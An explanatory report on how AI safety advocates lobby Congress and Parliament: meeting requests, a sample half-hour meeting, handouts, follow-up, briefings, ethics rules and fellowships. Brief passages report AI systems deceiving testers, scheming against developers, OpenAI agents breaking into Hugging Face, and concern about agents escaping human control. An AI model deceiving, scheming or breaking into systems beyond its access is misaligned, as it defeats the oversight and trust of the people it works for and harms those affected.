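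A similar email in late 2026 would face more competition. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that on 9 September OpenAI urged several congressional offices to act on AI. It helps if the staffer already knows the sender's name. Green-Lowe found that staffers who had read about CAIP in the news were more likely to accept a meeting. CAIP also met new people at its panels and happy hours.

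Congressional staff tend to prefer meeting requests from constituents to requests from lobbyists. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Face-to-Face with Congress* draws on almost 450 responses from congressional staff between 2010 and 2013. According to Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do’s and Don’ts* (2014), 64 per cent of the staffers preferred a request to come from a constituent, 7 per cent preferred one from a group's Washington representative, and the rest had no preference. These answers are old and not about AI, but the preference is unlikely to have reversed. A group with no constituents among its staff can ask a local supporter to make the request and come to the meeting.

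A meeting request can be very simple. The American Historical Association's *Congressional Meetings 101* (2026) suggests phoning the Washington office and asking for the scheduler or the legislative assistant who handles the issue. The caller gives her name, job and home town, says when she will be in Washington, and asks for 15 minutes. PauseAI prefers the request form on the member's website, if there is one, and tells volunteers to allow four to six weeks between request and meeting. That is somewhat longer than the two to four weeks' notice that 93 per cent of House schedulers wanted for meetings with members.

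PauseAI ranks meetings with the Washington office highest, even by video, because district offices mainly help constituents with their problems and do little policy work. García Martínez quotes Green-Lowe recalling a district office director who asked him in April 2025 for materials to help explain what a data centre was. An hour with such a director might still be worthwhile, but probably not to discuss model audits.

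Emails asking for a meeting often get no answer. Many staffers get hundreds of emails a day, according to the American Physical Society, so they may simply have missed the message. PauseAI's volunteers phone the office if they have heard nothing after two weeks. García Martínez followed up relentlessly and wrote that nobody had been angry with her and some had thanked her. Her one rule was never to reproach anyone for being slow. But people she annoyed may have kept ignoring her emails rather than complaining.

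At the end of a meeting, she also tried to ask whether a colleague might be interested. If she couldn't reach the colleague directly, she asked for an introduction. ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it started, and she found meetings noticeably easier to get once 40 or 50 parliamentarians supported the campaign and began introducing others. In Washington, some of the staffers Orpheus met passed him on to people they knew, and a few introduced him to members of Congress, two in total.

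### Preparing

Before he went to Washington, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most thought talking to Congress was important but were unsure how to do it. One fairly prominent person told him not to go, since a clumsy advocate might do harm. To prepare, he read political histories and rehearsed with policymakers he already knew, asking them for blunt criticism. He also practised in lower-stakes meetings.

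Preparing to meet a particular office mostly means reading. PauseAI has volunteers look up what the member has said about AI, which AI bills the member has cosponsored, and what priorities the member's website lists. They then look for a connection between AI and the member's interests. A member who cares about labour may want to hear about job losses, and one who cares about national security may want to hear about terrorists using AI.

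García Martínez warns against changing the message to please a party or a person, since colleagues compare notes and will notice. A visitor can follow both pieces of advice if she changes only which of her real concerns comes first, but she can easily go further than that. Orpheus mentioned loss of control and superintelligence in his meetings, but only in a longer list of dangers and seldom as his main point. Looking back, he thought he should have emphasized them more.

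García Martínez had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to need different approaches, but found that party mattered less than whether a politician had a background in computer science or a child working in the technology industry. Orpheus later wrote that advocates in Washington were also too sure they knew what Republicans or Democrats thought, when both parties were divided on AI.

*For Congressional Fly-Ins, Think Small* (Associations Now, 2012) reported that House chiefs of staff preferred no more than four visitors, so a group should decide beforehand who will speak about what. Visitors also have to pass through airport-style security, which can cut into the meeting. García Martínez once saw a man miss part of his slot in Parliament because guards found a can of chickpeas in his bag.

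### Explaining the risk to someone new to it

García Martínez starts with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She hands over the list of signatories, explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The listener then wants to know why these people are worried, and she can explain. If she started by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove an outlandish claim on her own slight authority.

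Some listeners reply that chief executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investors. García Martínez considers this a fair concern, but answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some former employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

She does not discuss the fact that the signatories agreed on a priority and not on any law, so a staffer can accept every name on the list and still see no reason to support the visitor's bill. Advocates also disagree about whether to start with extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey in which public concern about loss of control over AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, and contrasts this with the crowds at town meetings about data centres. This evidence is about voters rather than congressional staff,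 but staff pay attention to what voters turn up for.

Once the listener is interested, jargon is the main danger. García Martínez avoids terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", and explains how AI works before she says that it can deceive people. She usually says that AI is "grown, not built", because engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns from vast amounts of data, and its developers can't directly see why it behaves as it does. She also corrects misconceptions early. An AI system can scheme against its developers simply because deception serves its goal, but many people assume that it must be conscious or evil to do so.

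The case has to be simple enough for the listener to repeat later. A politician who supports a campaign will have to explain why to colleagues and voters, and a detailed argument is hard to recall after a week. A legislative assistant likewise has to pass the case on to the legislative director in a few sentences. García Martínez therefore likes to compare AI with bridges and new medicines, which have to meet safety standards before the public uses them. She keeps these comparisons short because a long one can draw the conversation away from AI.

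A parliamentarian once stopped García Martínez halfway through one of these explanations to ask what he or she could do about it. García Martínez has since mentioned possible next steps much earlier. For British politicians, the first step was usually to support ControlAI's statement, which takes a minute, but some went further. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, two of its supporters later co-sponsored an amendment that would require the government to report on AI emergencies, including any caused by superintelligence.

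Her advice needs adjusting for Washington. Of her 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone, whereas someone lobbying Congress will nearly always meet staff. In Britain she had 45 minutes and usually a colleague with her. She found staffers better for trying out new arguments, because they asked more questions and told her frankly what they hadn't understood.

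Some American volunteers may not know that the advice is British. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) offers free documents for meetings in Washington, including a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for the visitor's own use. Both the *Printouts* and the sheet describe ControlAI's lessons as coming from more than 140 "congressional briefings", although all of them were British. The sheet also gives ControlAI's British success rate without naming the country. A volunteer who repeated either claim to a staffer would mislead her, presumably unintentionally.

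The cheat sheet also has visitors say, wrongly, that experts disagree only about whether the risk of catastrophe is 10 or 50 per cent, and that "even the floor is 10%". Many AI researchers put the risk well below 10 per cent, and a staffer could easily find one. García Martínez thinks lawmakers value visitors who say how certain they are of each claim and admit when a question is outside their field. Visitors who give a false figure quickly lose that advantage.

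### Half an hour with a legislative assistant

Suppose two people visit the legislative assistant who covers technology for a member of the House science committee. One is a nurse from the member's district, and the other works for a 501(c)(4) that supports an imaginary bill requiring outside tests of frontier models before release and better protection against model theft. They have 30 minutes, the length PauseAI and CAIP plan for, but they know that the American Historical Association tells its members to expect 15, possibly in a corridor.

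In the first three minutes, the nurse says where she lives and works. The advocate thanks the assistant for a question the member asked at a recent hearing and says in one sentence that they hope the member will cosponsor the bill. PauseAI would save this request until minute 15, after introductions and ten minutes on the problem and its solution. The *Meet with Lawmakers Toolkit* from AGU, a scientific society, puts the request before the explanation. Asking early is safer when a vote or a phone call might end the meeting, and the assistant can listen to the explanation with the request in mind. It works only if the request is modest, since a call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, for example, would need explaining first.

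In minutes 3 to 5, the advocate asks what the assistant has already done on AI and what she would like to know. Orpheus began in much the same way. Most staffers told him to go ahead with his own material, but the few who had a question saved him from explaining the wrong thing. This assistant has read about AI and cyberattacks but has never heard anyone explain loss of control.

In minutes 5 to 8, the advocate shows her the 2023 statement, with Hinton, Bengio and the company heads marked, and gives her time to read the names.

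In minutes 8 to 12, he explains that developers grow these systems and don't fully understand them, and describes one experiment in which a model deceived the people testing it. The nurse then speaks for a minute or two. She says no new drug reaches her patients without trials, and it worries her that a company can release a far more powerful technology on its own judgement.

In minutes 12 to 15, the assistant says politely that this sounds like science fiction. Torres suggests answering that the people building the technology are the ones warning about it, and that nuclear fission went from a laboratory discovery to Hiroshima in under seven years. The first point is good, although the assistant may then bring up the investors. The second proves little, since many technologies that people feared never arrived. The advocate does better to admit that it sounded like science fiction to him too,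 and then return to the experiment, which has already happened. He can add that the bill would require tests whether or not the worst predictions are right.

In minutes 15 to 20, the assistant asks whether Chinese companies will overtake American ones that have to stop for tests, a question Orpheus also heard often. Torres would answer that no country wins if anyone builds a superintelligence they can't control, and that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree on nuclear weapons. Green-Lowe argued that safety rules serve American interests even without a treaty. He wrote that much of China's progress comes from copying American work, so better security would slow China more than the tests would slow America. He also thought that waiting three more weeks to test a model would do harm only if a rushed superintelligence would still share its makers' values and three weeks would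 decide the race. He considered both unlikely. If each had a one in ten chance, and they were independent, the chance of both would be one in a hundred.

The advocate uses the argument about theft first because it starts from American interests, which Orpheus later advised people to remember are the US government's main concern. Green-Lowe's calculation is weaker. An assistant who trusts the companies to make AI safe will reject his first assumption, and three-week delays add up if they apply to every new model. If she points this out, the advocate can say that he doesn't know how long the tests would take in practice and offer to send her an estimate, which also gives him a reason to write to her.

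In minutes 20 to 23, he asks again whether the member will cosponsor the bill. The assistant says she can't speak for her boss but will pass it on, which is the answer PauseAI tells its volunteers to expect. He then asks for something she can do herself, which is to tell them which parts of a draft framework for governing frontier models the member might support. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft in June, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes it as one of the texts Congress now has to consider.

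In minutes 23 to 28, the visitors ask the questions. They ask about the member's priorities this session, which other offices are working on the issue, and who on the committee staff would handle the bill. PauseAI gives this stage ten minutes. On Torres's timetable, the visitors talk for 22 minutes and have eight left for both questions and the request, which hardly fits his advice to listen. The advocate writes down only a few key words, because frantic note-taking can make the other person uneasy, as García Martínez found with one parliamentarian.

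In minutes 28 to 30, the visitors thank the assistant, leave a one-page summary and a business card, and say when they will be in touch. Nobody has mentioned campaign money. A House chief of staff told the Congressional Management Foundation that visitors who do so are breaking the rules and implying that the member is for sale. CAIP had particular reason to be careful because it had endorsed two candidates for Congress.

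### What the office keeps

Orpheus arrived in Washington without a handout. His response to the federal agency was more than 20 pages long, and he later wished he had made it much shorter. Halfway through the trip, he printed a one-page summary of his employer and its proposals, which worked better. He also wished he had brought business cards, which staffers seemed to love.

Survey evidence supports his view. Of the 50 House chiefs of staff whom the Congressional Management Foundation surveyed, 94 per cent (about 47 people) found a summary of one or two pages helpful, but only 18 per cent (about 9) said the same of a document of five pages or more. Roll Call's *Dos and Don'ts for Successful Fly-Ins* (2013) reports that only about a third of House staff thought most of the material groups left behind was helpful, which suggests that short documents can be unhelpful too.

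Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), the handout that goes with his cheat sheet, is four pages long. It has quotations from company heads, poll results, and a dozen or so incidents and statistics about misbehaving AI systems, with recommendations only on the last page. The first recommendation is to request briefings, one from the intelligence services and one from ControlAI, which any office can do. The others are to direct the defence and homeland security departments to treat superintelligence as a threat, and to support an international treaty. One representative can speak in favour of those but can't bring them about. The document would probably do more good as a single page that began with the briefing request.

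Many staffers asked Orpheus for a draft bill, particularly on the licensing system he was recommending. He didn't have one, and he concluded that offices take visitors more seriously if they bring one. A commenter on the account by Orpheus and hath, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, said that staffers dislike it when someone brings them a new problem and expects them to solve it, and would rather have a finished text that they can rewrite or throw away. CAIP's model bill met this need. A short bill works well with a one-page summary, since the assistant can read the summary and give the bill to a lawyer.

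Advocates can also bring press articles. García Martínez usually brought a selection to show that the public was paying attention, and more often than not the parliamentarian asked to keep them.

### Following up

The American Historical Association tells visitors to send a thank-you email within 24 hours, repeating the request and attaching the handout. Associations Now (2014) reported that 86 per cent of staffers called a follow-up email with material attached helpful. PauseAI also recommends a second email after two weeks, asking whether the member has decided, and a second meeting after four weeks or more if there is something to discuss, such as the bill's progress through committee. For the imaginary bill, the advocate would thank the assistant that evening, send the promised estimate within a few days, and write again two weeks later.

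Once his paper was ready, Orpheus wrote to everyone he had met, and he sent personal messages after the best meetings. A minority of staffers then sent him further questions or introduced him to colleagues, and some wanted to work on proposals with him. He thought most of the trip's impact came from this minority.

Green-Lowe planned for return visits from the start. At the quarterly meetings, his team told staffers who else was working on AI risk and offered to introduce them to technical experts, worried constituents and companies that favoured safety rules. This gave staffers something from the second and third meetings besides the same request. But congressional staff call people who write too often "pen pals", and Associations Now warns its readers not to become one.

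### Where meetings fail

A meeting can feel successful because the staffer listens, asks good questions and thanks the visitors warmly, even when the member has no seat on the relevant committee and no wish to lead. The commenter who had worked in Washington warned that offices hire many staffers partly for their skill at pretending to listen. Most of the offices Orpheus visited did not intend to lead on AI, so it helps to have a smaller request ready. A member who won't write a bill may still cosponsor one or mention it to a colleague on the committee.

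Other meetings fail because the visitors never ask for anything. Advocates who care about extinction can easily spend the whole half hour on the danger, and charities have an extra reason to hold back because their lobbying is limited. They can still ask for things that don't involve a bill, such as a second meeting with a technical expert or an introduction to the committee staff. A group that asks for nothing may lose the help of someone like García Martínez's parliamentarian, who was ready to help but did not know how.

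Even a clear request can be forgotten if nobody follows up. A legislative assistant who promises to talk to her boss may mean it and then have a budget vote, two hearings and a hundred other emails that week. PauseAI's two-week reminder is meant for such cases. Following up also helps the visitors judge the office's interest, because if a staffer has not mentioned the bill to anyone after two reminders, the answer is probably no.

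The hardest loss to prevent is a contact changing jobs. Orpheus found about four staffers who, in his view, cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill along. If one left, he would lose a quarter of his best contacts. A staffer who stayed for the average tenure of about three years could have about twelve of CAIP's quarterly meetings. Advocates can reduce the damage by getting to know a second person in each office, asking a departing contact who will take over AI, and keeping that contact's personal contact details, since people who leave one congressional office often go on to work in another.

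## Briefings, demonstrations and courses for staff

An office meeting reaches one or two staffers, while a panel or exhibition reaches a roomful in an afternoon and a university seminar can last three days. Safety groups organise some of the short events themselves. Companies, universities, foundations and members of Congress also run events, which may or may not include a speaker from a safety group.

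### Panels and receptions

CAIP hosted 20 events in a little under two years. Its panels combined AI with a subject that congressional staff already followed, such as music, education or national security. A legislative assistant who handles copyright has a reason to attend a discussion of AI and music, even if she has never heard of CAIP and would ignore an email about extinction. CAIP invited speakers with impressive credentials and a range of views, and they often had lively debates.

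According to Green-Lowe, the panels' main purpose was to meet staffers who did not yet know CAIP, but he also thought they taught staffers something about AI's dangers. In his experience, looking closely at any use of AI tended to bring up some of its more threatening uses. This is plausible for a panel on national security. A panel on music is more likely to discuss who gets paid when a model is trained on recordings, and a staffer could leave with a firm opinion on copyright without having thought about losing control of AI. Such a panel helps CAIP's cause mainly if a meeting follows. Green-Lowe counted events and meetings separately, so it is unclear how many of CAIP's 406 meetings resulted from an event.

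CAIP's happy hours had the same purpose but no programme. Staffers, AI researchers and other policy people talked over drinks, and CAIP's team introduced itself to people it had not met.

These events were cheap. CAIP set aside 3 per cent of its $1.6 million annual budget for them, or about $48,000, which is a little under $5,000 each at ten or so events a year. The full cost was higher because this figure excludes the salaries of the people who found speakers, wrote invitations and staffed the door.

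An outside group can't book a room in a House office building by itself, even for a small panel. A member's office or a committee has to agree to reserve one.

### The Rayburn exhibition

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held its most ambitious event, an exhibition, on 24 February 2025 in the Rayburn House Office Building, where many representatives have their offices. Teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks, and staffers could try the tools and question the researchers. CAIP's press release, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, mentions tools that designed new viruses, created audio deepfakes (fake recordings of people's voices) or misrepresented drone deployments.

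Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, toured the exhibits for half an hour. He is the only member of Congress CAIP named as a visitor. The group wrote that "many" staffers came but gave no number.

A deepfaked voice needs little explanation, because anyone can hear whether it is convincing. But a staffer who watches a program design a virus can't tell whether the virus would work, or how much laboratory skill it would take to make. The drone demonstration was perhaps the closest to CAIP's worry about losing control of AI, but a visitor would still have to ask whether the system had misled people on its own initiative or because someone had told it to.

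Fonseca writes in *U.S. Capitol — AI Congressional Demo Speaker* that he and Andrew Bell presented work on AI safety and explainability, the study of why a model produces a particular output, at a congressional demonstration organised by CAIP. He gives no date, but it was presumably this event. His page doesn't describe what the staffers thought of the presenters.

In its press release, CAIP called the exhibitors "leading AI research groups". Three months later, in his appeal for donations, Green-Lowe called them university AI safety teams and counted the exhibition as CAIP's first in-person grassroots event. Both descriptions can be true, since students do a great deal of AI research. But the exhibitors were there as both researchers and campaigners, and a staffer might trust a research group to present both sides of a question but expect a campaigner to present only one.

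CAIP also said in the press release that it was confident the exhibition would help persuade Congress to pass laws protecting the public from "unreliable AI". The phrase was mild for a group whose director was most worried about bioweapons, AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and humanity's gradual loss of power to machines. CAIP may have judged that a phrase anyone could agree with would attract more visitors.

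Congress passed no such law, and a single afternoon was unlikely to produce one. Foster has remained active on AI. In September 2026, according to IAPP, he and Ted Lieu were leading a push for a House select committee on AI with subpoena power if the Democrats won back the chamber. The exhibition does not deserve credit for this, because a physicist who spends half an hour looking at AI demonstrations is probably interested already. CAIP most needed to persuade the members who did not attend.

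### Why staff need to see the technology

Many Senate staffers can't use the most capable AI tools at work. In spring 2026, the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its cybersecurity, sent staff a message offering them three chat services, from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). The sergeant at arms has not authorised agents, which are AI programs that carry out a requested task by themselves, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

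The Senate has reason to be careful, since an AI agent with access to an office's files might send them elsewhere. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank that studies government institutions, told NPR that this risk was real but not the best explanation for the delay, which he blamed on incentives inside the Senate. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that large companies with sensitive customer data already use such tools. His members would presumably like the Senate to use them too, but safety groups could also make his complaint that legislators are writing rules for technology many of them have never used.

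The restriction makes demonstrations more useful. Much of the worry about loss of control concerns agents, and a staffer who has only used a chatbot to summarise documents may find it hard to picture an AI system that pursues a goal for hours and hides what it has done. She could try an agent at home, but most people who work 50 hours a week won't.

### Models without safeguards

On 22 April 2026, a research centre tied to the Department of Homeland Security gave a closed demonstration in the House. It showed members how AI models respond to requests about violent attacks, including attacks on schools, once someone has removed the safeguards that normally make them refuse.

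Some members spoke to reporters as they left. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, said that what he had seen after briefly typing in questions was "very scary" and that guardrails were needed to keep children safe. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, was struck by how much of the technology was "readily off the shelf", according to Axios.

CAIP's exhibition, by contrast, drew one named member, a Democrat. Part of the difference is probably due to the presenter, since a centre with ties to the government doesn't have to prove that it is serious. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee also deal with terrorism as part of their job. The centre's demonstration had a single subject that every parent understands, while visitors to the Rayburn exhibition had to make sense of viruses, voices and drones between meetings.

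The demonstration concerned people who misuse AI, and the models did what their users asked. Loss of control involves models that do things nobody asked for, so the demonstration doesn't by itself give members a reason to take superintelligence more seriously, though a safety group might hope it would have that effect. Ogles's remark also points to a different kind of law. If dangerous models are easy to obtain, a rule that applies only to the next generation of frontier models would do little about them.

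### Briefings by the companies

In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Both companies had new models that were unusually good at hacking. Anthropic was withholding its model, Mythos Preview, from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber to some users before others. The briefings covered what these models meant for critical infrastructure, some of whose operators have little money for security.

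OpenAI told Axios that it had held several briefings with House and Senate committees that week and one with the White House. Anthropic described its own as part of regular contact with congressional staff about what its models can do and what this means for national security. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, had also been holding private roundtables with technology executives. He said such contact helped make sure "Congress is asking the right questions".

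No safety group could have given those briefings, because the companies were describing models that almost nobody outside had used, and classified sessions are open only to people with a security clearance. Staff who attended can't share the details with a safety group to check whether they are accurate.

A company may describe its model's dangers accurately and still give the committee a one-sided account. The briefings also touched on a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in stopping this. Both were also working to give federal agencies access to their new models, so the government was a potential customer as well as a regulator.

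Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, sees the same problem with chip exports. Nvidia knows more about chips than any congressional office, but it earns money selling them abroad. Transformer argues that company briefings fill a gap left by the shortage of independent expertise in Congress. Hammond says that staffers often come to him knowing only that "my boss wants to do something on AI". A staffer in that position will probably listen to whoever explains the issue first, and the companies have more people available to do so.

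### Sessions that members convene

A member of Congress can bring colleagues to a briefing more easily than any outside group can. On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing in the Capitol on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. His letter inviting other senators, which Curi (2026) saw and reported on in *Scoop*, set aside an hour from 4 p.m. It mentioned a viral post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, took the dangers seriously.

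The three speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Hinton is a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks from technology. Cotra told members about the evidence from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She was one of the independent researchers who had investigated it.

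Sanders invited both parties, and members of both the House and Senate came. Nearly all of them were Democrats. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), the only Republican was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. Kennedy already had his own bill to stop AI agents from escaping human control. He had tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

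Sanders's politics may explain the lopsided attendance. He had already proposed legislation to pause AI development, and a Republican who came to hear him would have risked seeming to support it. President Trump had also dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" that week. The same three speakers might have drawn a different audience if a Republican committee chair had convened the briefing.

Safety groups helped, but no report credits them with organising the briefing. The clearest link is Tegmark, whose institute had hosted a public conference in Washington the day before, at which Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both spoke, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. The National's *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders* (2026) calls the event the Pro-Human Assembly. It was meant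 for a much wider audience than congressional staff. The speakers included the actress Ashley Judd, who talked about deepfakes, and parents whose children had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

At the conference, Sanders and Bannon agreed about the danger of AI but wanted opposite policies towards China. Sanders called for a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and investors. An institute that brings such people together can show a congressional office that worry about AI crosses party lines, but it still has to find a bill that both sides would vote for.

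Outsiders know about the closed briefing from people who talked to reporters afterwards. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that Hinton told them Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards. A briefing is less formal than a hearing, as HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, so nobody testified under oath and there is no transcript. The accounts in SBS, NDTV Profit and HuffPost Greece all rely on NBC News, so they don't independently confirm one another.

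Sanders also led a public panel in the Capitol on 29 April 2026, which lasted about 75 minutes and was streamed live. Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke alongside two Chinese experts who joined online. Anyone can examine what the speakers claimed at the panel, whereas only those in the room could question any figure Tegmark gave in September. At the panel, he said the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI was probably "a lot higher than 20%", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

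Private sessions let members admit that they don't understand something without the risk that an opponent will use the clip in an advertisement. Critics think this benefit doesn't justify excluding the public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object to the nine "AI Insight Forums" that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised from 2023. Technology executives had exceptional access to senators there, and neither the press nor the public could assess what they said. The resulting report emphasised new funding for AI and, in the critics' view, offered little on guardrails.

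Hickok and Rotenberg had warned Schumer about this in a June 2023 letter written with Encode, then called Encode Justice. They asked him to publish the briefing materials and open later meetings to the public. They also partly blame the closed forums for the Senate's failure to pass AI bills in those years. That is hard to establish, since most bills fail, including many that had public hearings. Their complaint about missing records is stronger, and it applies equally to private briefings by speakers who want more regulation.

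When members of Congress choose what to discuss about AI, they don't necessarily choose catastrophic risks. At a House subcommittee roundtable in 2026, described in an article on Rep. Min's website, one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive government data into chatbots. Another asked whether it should be illegal to use someone's likeness in AI-generated pornography, and a third feared that a military AI system might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds. A safety group with a speaker at such a session would have to compete with these subjects for time.

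### University seminars

Universities can teach staff for days at a time. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a seminar, "The Future of AI", on its campus from 31 March to 2 April 2026. The filing published by the House Committee on Ethics (2026) contains the invitation, part of the programme and the list of people invited. MIT paid for travel and hotels with a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds science and education.

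The sessions covered subjects such as national security, competition with China, transport, manufacturing and schools. On the last day alone, the staffers had about six and a half hours of talks, discussion and laboratory visits. That equals 13 half-hour office meetings, or more than three years of meetings at CAIP's rate of one visit a quarter.

MIT invited more than 150 House staffers for a limited number of places. They included staff of the Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and of Foster, Lieu and Obernolte, who all work on AI legislation. The invitation said the seminar was open only to senior staff who handled AI policy, but the list also included legislative correspondents and at least one staff assistant. This suggests that MIT chose people partly by the subject they covered, or that it used the word "senior" to make the invitation more attractive.

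MIT had its own interests in the seminar, though that doesn't make the teaching wrong. Like other research universities, it depends heavily on federal grants, and staffers who have spent three pleasant days on campus may remember it when Congress decides on science funding. MIT's Washington office helped to organise the seminar, and the programme included a visit to the university's fusion energy centre, which has little to do with AI policy.

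Stanford runs a similar boot camp for congressional staff every year. The August 2026 programme from Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, included a talk by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on AI and the future of work, a session on health care and a visit to a robotics centre. The Foundation for American Innovation organises dinners and expert sessions for senior policymakers and takes them to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

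A small safety group would struggle to match any of this. It has no campus to show people, and flights and hotels for 30 staffers could easily use up CAIP's entire annual events budget. Such a group could more realistically get one of its experts invited as a speaker.

### What the ethics rules allow

House and Senate rules bar members and staff from accepting most gifts from lobbyists or from organisations that employ or hire them, so a registered safety group generally can't take a legislative assistant out to dinner. Two exceptions cover most of its events. Staff may accept drinks and snacks that aren't a meal, so a happy hour is usually fine. They may also attend a "widely attended" event free of charge, and eat there, if the event relates to their official duties and the organiser expects at least 25 people from outside Congress. A sit-down lunch for a dozen staffers and two lobbyists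 wouldn't normally qualify.

Travel has stricter rules, because a free trip is worth more than a plate of snacks. The chambers differ on several points:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve the trip beforehand | Committee on Ethics | Select Committee on Ethics |
| Longest trip within the United States | Four days | Three days, not counting travel |
| Trips from sponsors that employ or hire lobbyists | A one-day event, usually with one night's stay | A one-day event, usually with one night's stay |
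| Sponsors exempt from the one-day limit | Universities and colleges | 501(c)(3) organisations |
| Deadline for reporting the trip afterwards | 15 days | 30 days |

CAIP, as a 501(c)(4) with lobbyists on its staff, could have paid for a congressional staffer to visit an AI laboratory for one day. A 501(c)(3) that employs a lobbyist could take Senate staff on a three-day trip, but House staff for only one day. MIT could host staff from both chambers for longer because it is a university and a charity. The rules therefore favour universities over advocacy groups as teachers, regardless of what they would teach.

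MIT's filing shows how much paperwork a trip involves. The university sent invitations on 6 February and asked for applications by 26 February, so that staff could send their forms to the ethics committees by 2 March. One policy assistant on the House science committee received approval on 30 March, the day before the seminar began.

She had 15 days after returning to file a disclosure form, signed by both her and the member who employed her, along with a form from the sponsor. On the disclosure form, which comes from the Clerk of the House, the traveller reports who paid, where and when she travelled, whether a relative came too, and which meetings and events she attended. Deliberately giving false answers can be a crime. Staff who have to file an annual financial statement must also list travel expenses of more than $525 from a single source.

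The hospitality rules produce a better public record than the quarterly lobbying reports, which don't name the offices a lobbyist visited. Anyone can look up which staffer went to Cambridge and who paid for the trip. But the rules don't apply when a company briefs a committee's staff at the Capitol without providing a meal. Such a briefing may influence a bill more than three days at MIT would, and may leave no comparable record.

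### Fellows inside the office

A fellowship goes further than a course because it puts an expert in the office for months. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts on emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains people already working in Congress or the administration. Hammond considers technical talent scarce in Congress, especially on the right.

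The office gets skilled help at little or no cost to its budget. A fellow can read a bill on frontier models and tell the legislative director which definition won't work, or explain what a company left out of its briefing. Wagstaff, the former NASA computer scientist, did this kind of work during her year in the Senate.

Critics object that whoever pays for the fellow gains influence over the office. A lobbyist gets a half-hour meeting, whereas a fellow works in the office and may help decide which lobbyists get one. The donor can gain this influence without instructing the fellow, by funding a programme that selects people who already share its view of what matters. Those people may later take permanent jobs in government. Under disclosure law, a fellow who works as a member of the staff counts as an official whom others lobby, so the donor has no lobbying to report when the fellow recommends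 a bill.

In 2023, Politico criticised Open Philanthropy, which paid for fellows in congressional offices and wanted Congress to take catastrophic risk seriously. Others complain that fellowships too often have links to the technology industry, which mostly wants lighter rules. Both criticisms could be true of different programmes, or even of one programme whose donors fear AI and own shares in AI companies. But people who suspect the same fellows of opposite loyalties can't all be right. Comparing what offices with fellows did with what similar offices without them did would be the way to find out, but no such comparison has figured in the dispute.

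The usual reply is that Congress doesn't have enough expertise of its own. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks privately funded technology fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he also finds it odd that Congress depends on them. He asked in Transformer why "we are leaning on the tech private sector" when Congress could hire people itself.

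Congress once had a better source of advice on complicated technologies, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created it in 1972, and it produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Committee heads requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s, when Newt Gingrich and other Republicans wanted a smaller government. Since 2019 a team at GAO, Congress's audit office, has taken on some of the same work. The team, which Kosar calls "better than nothing", has grown from 49 people to more than 100.

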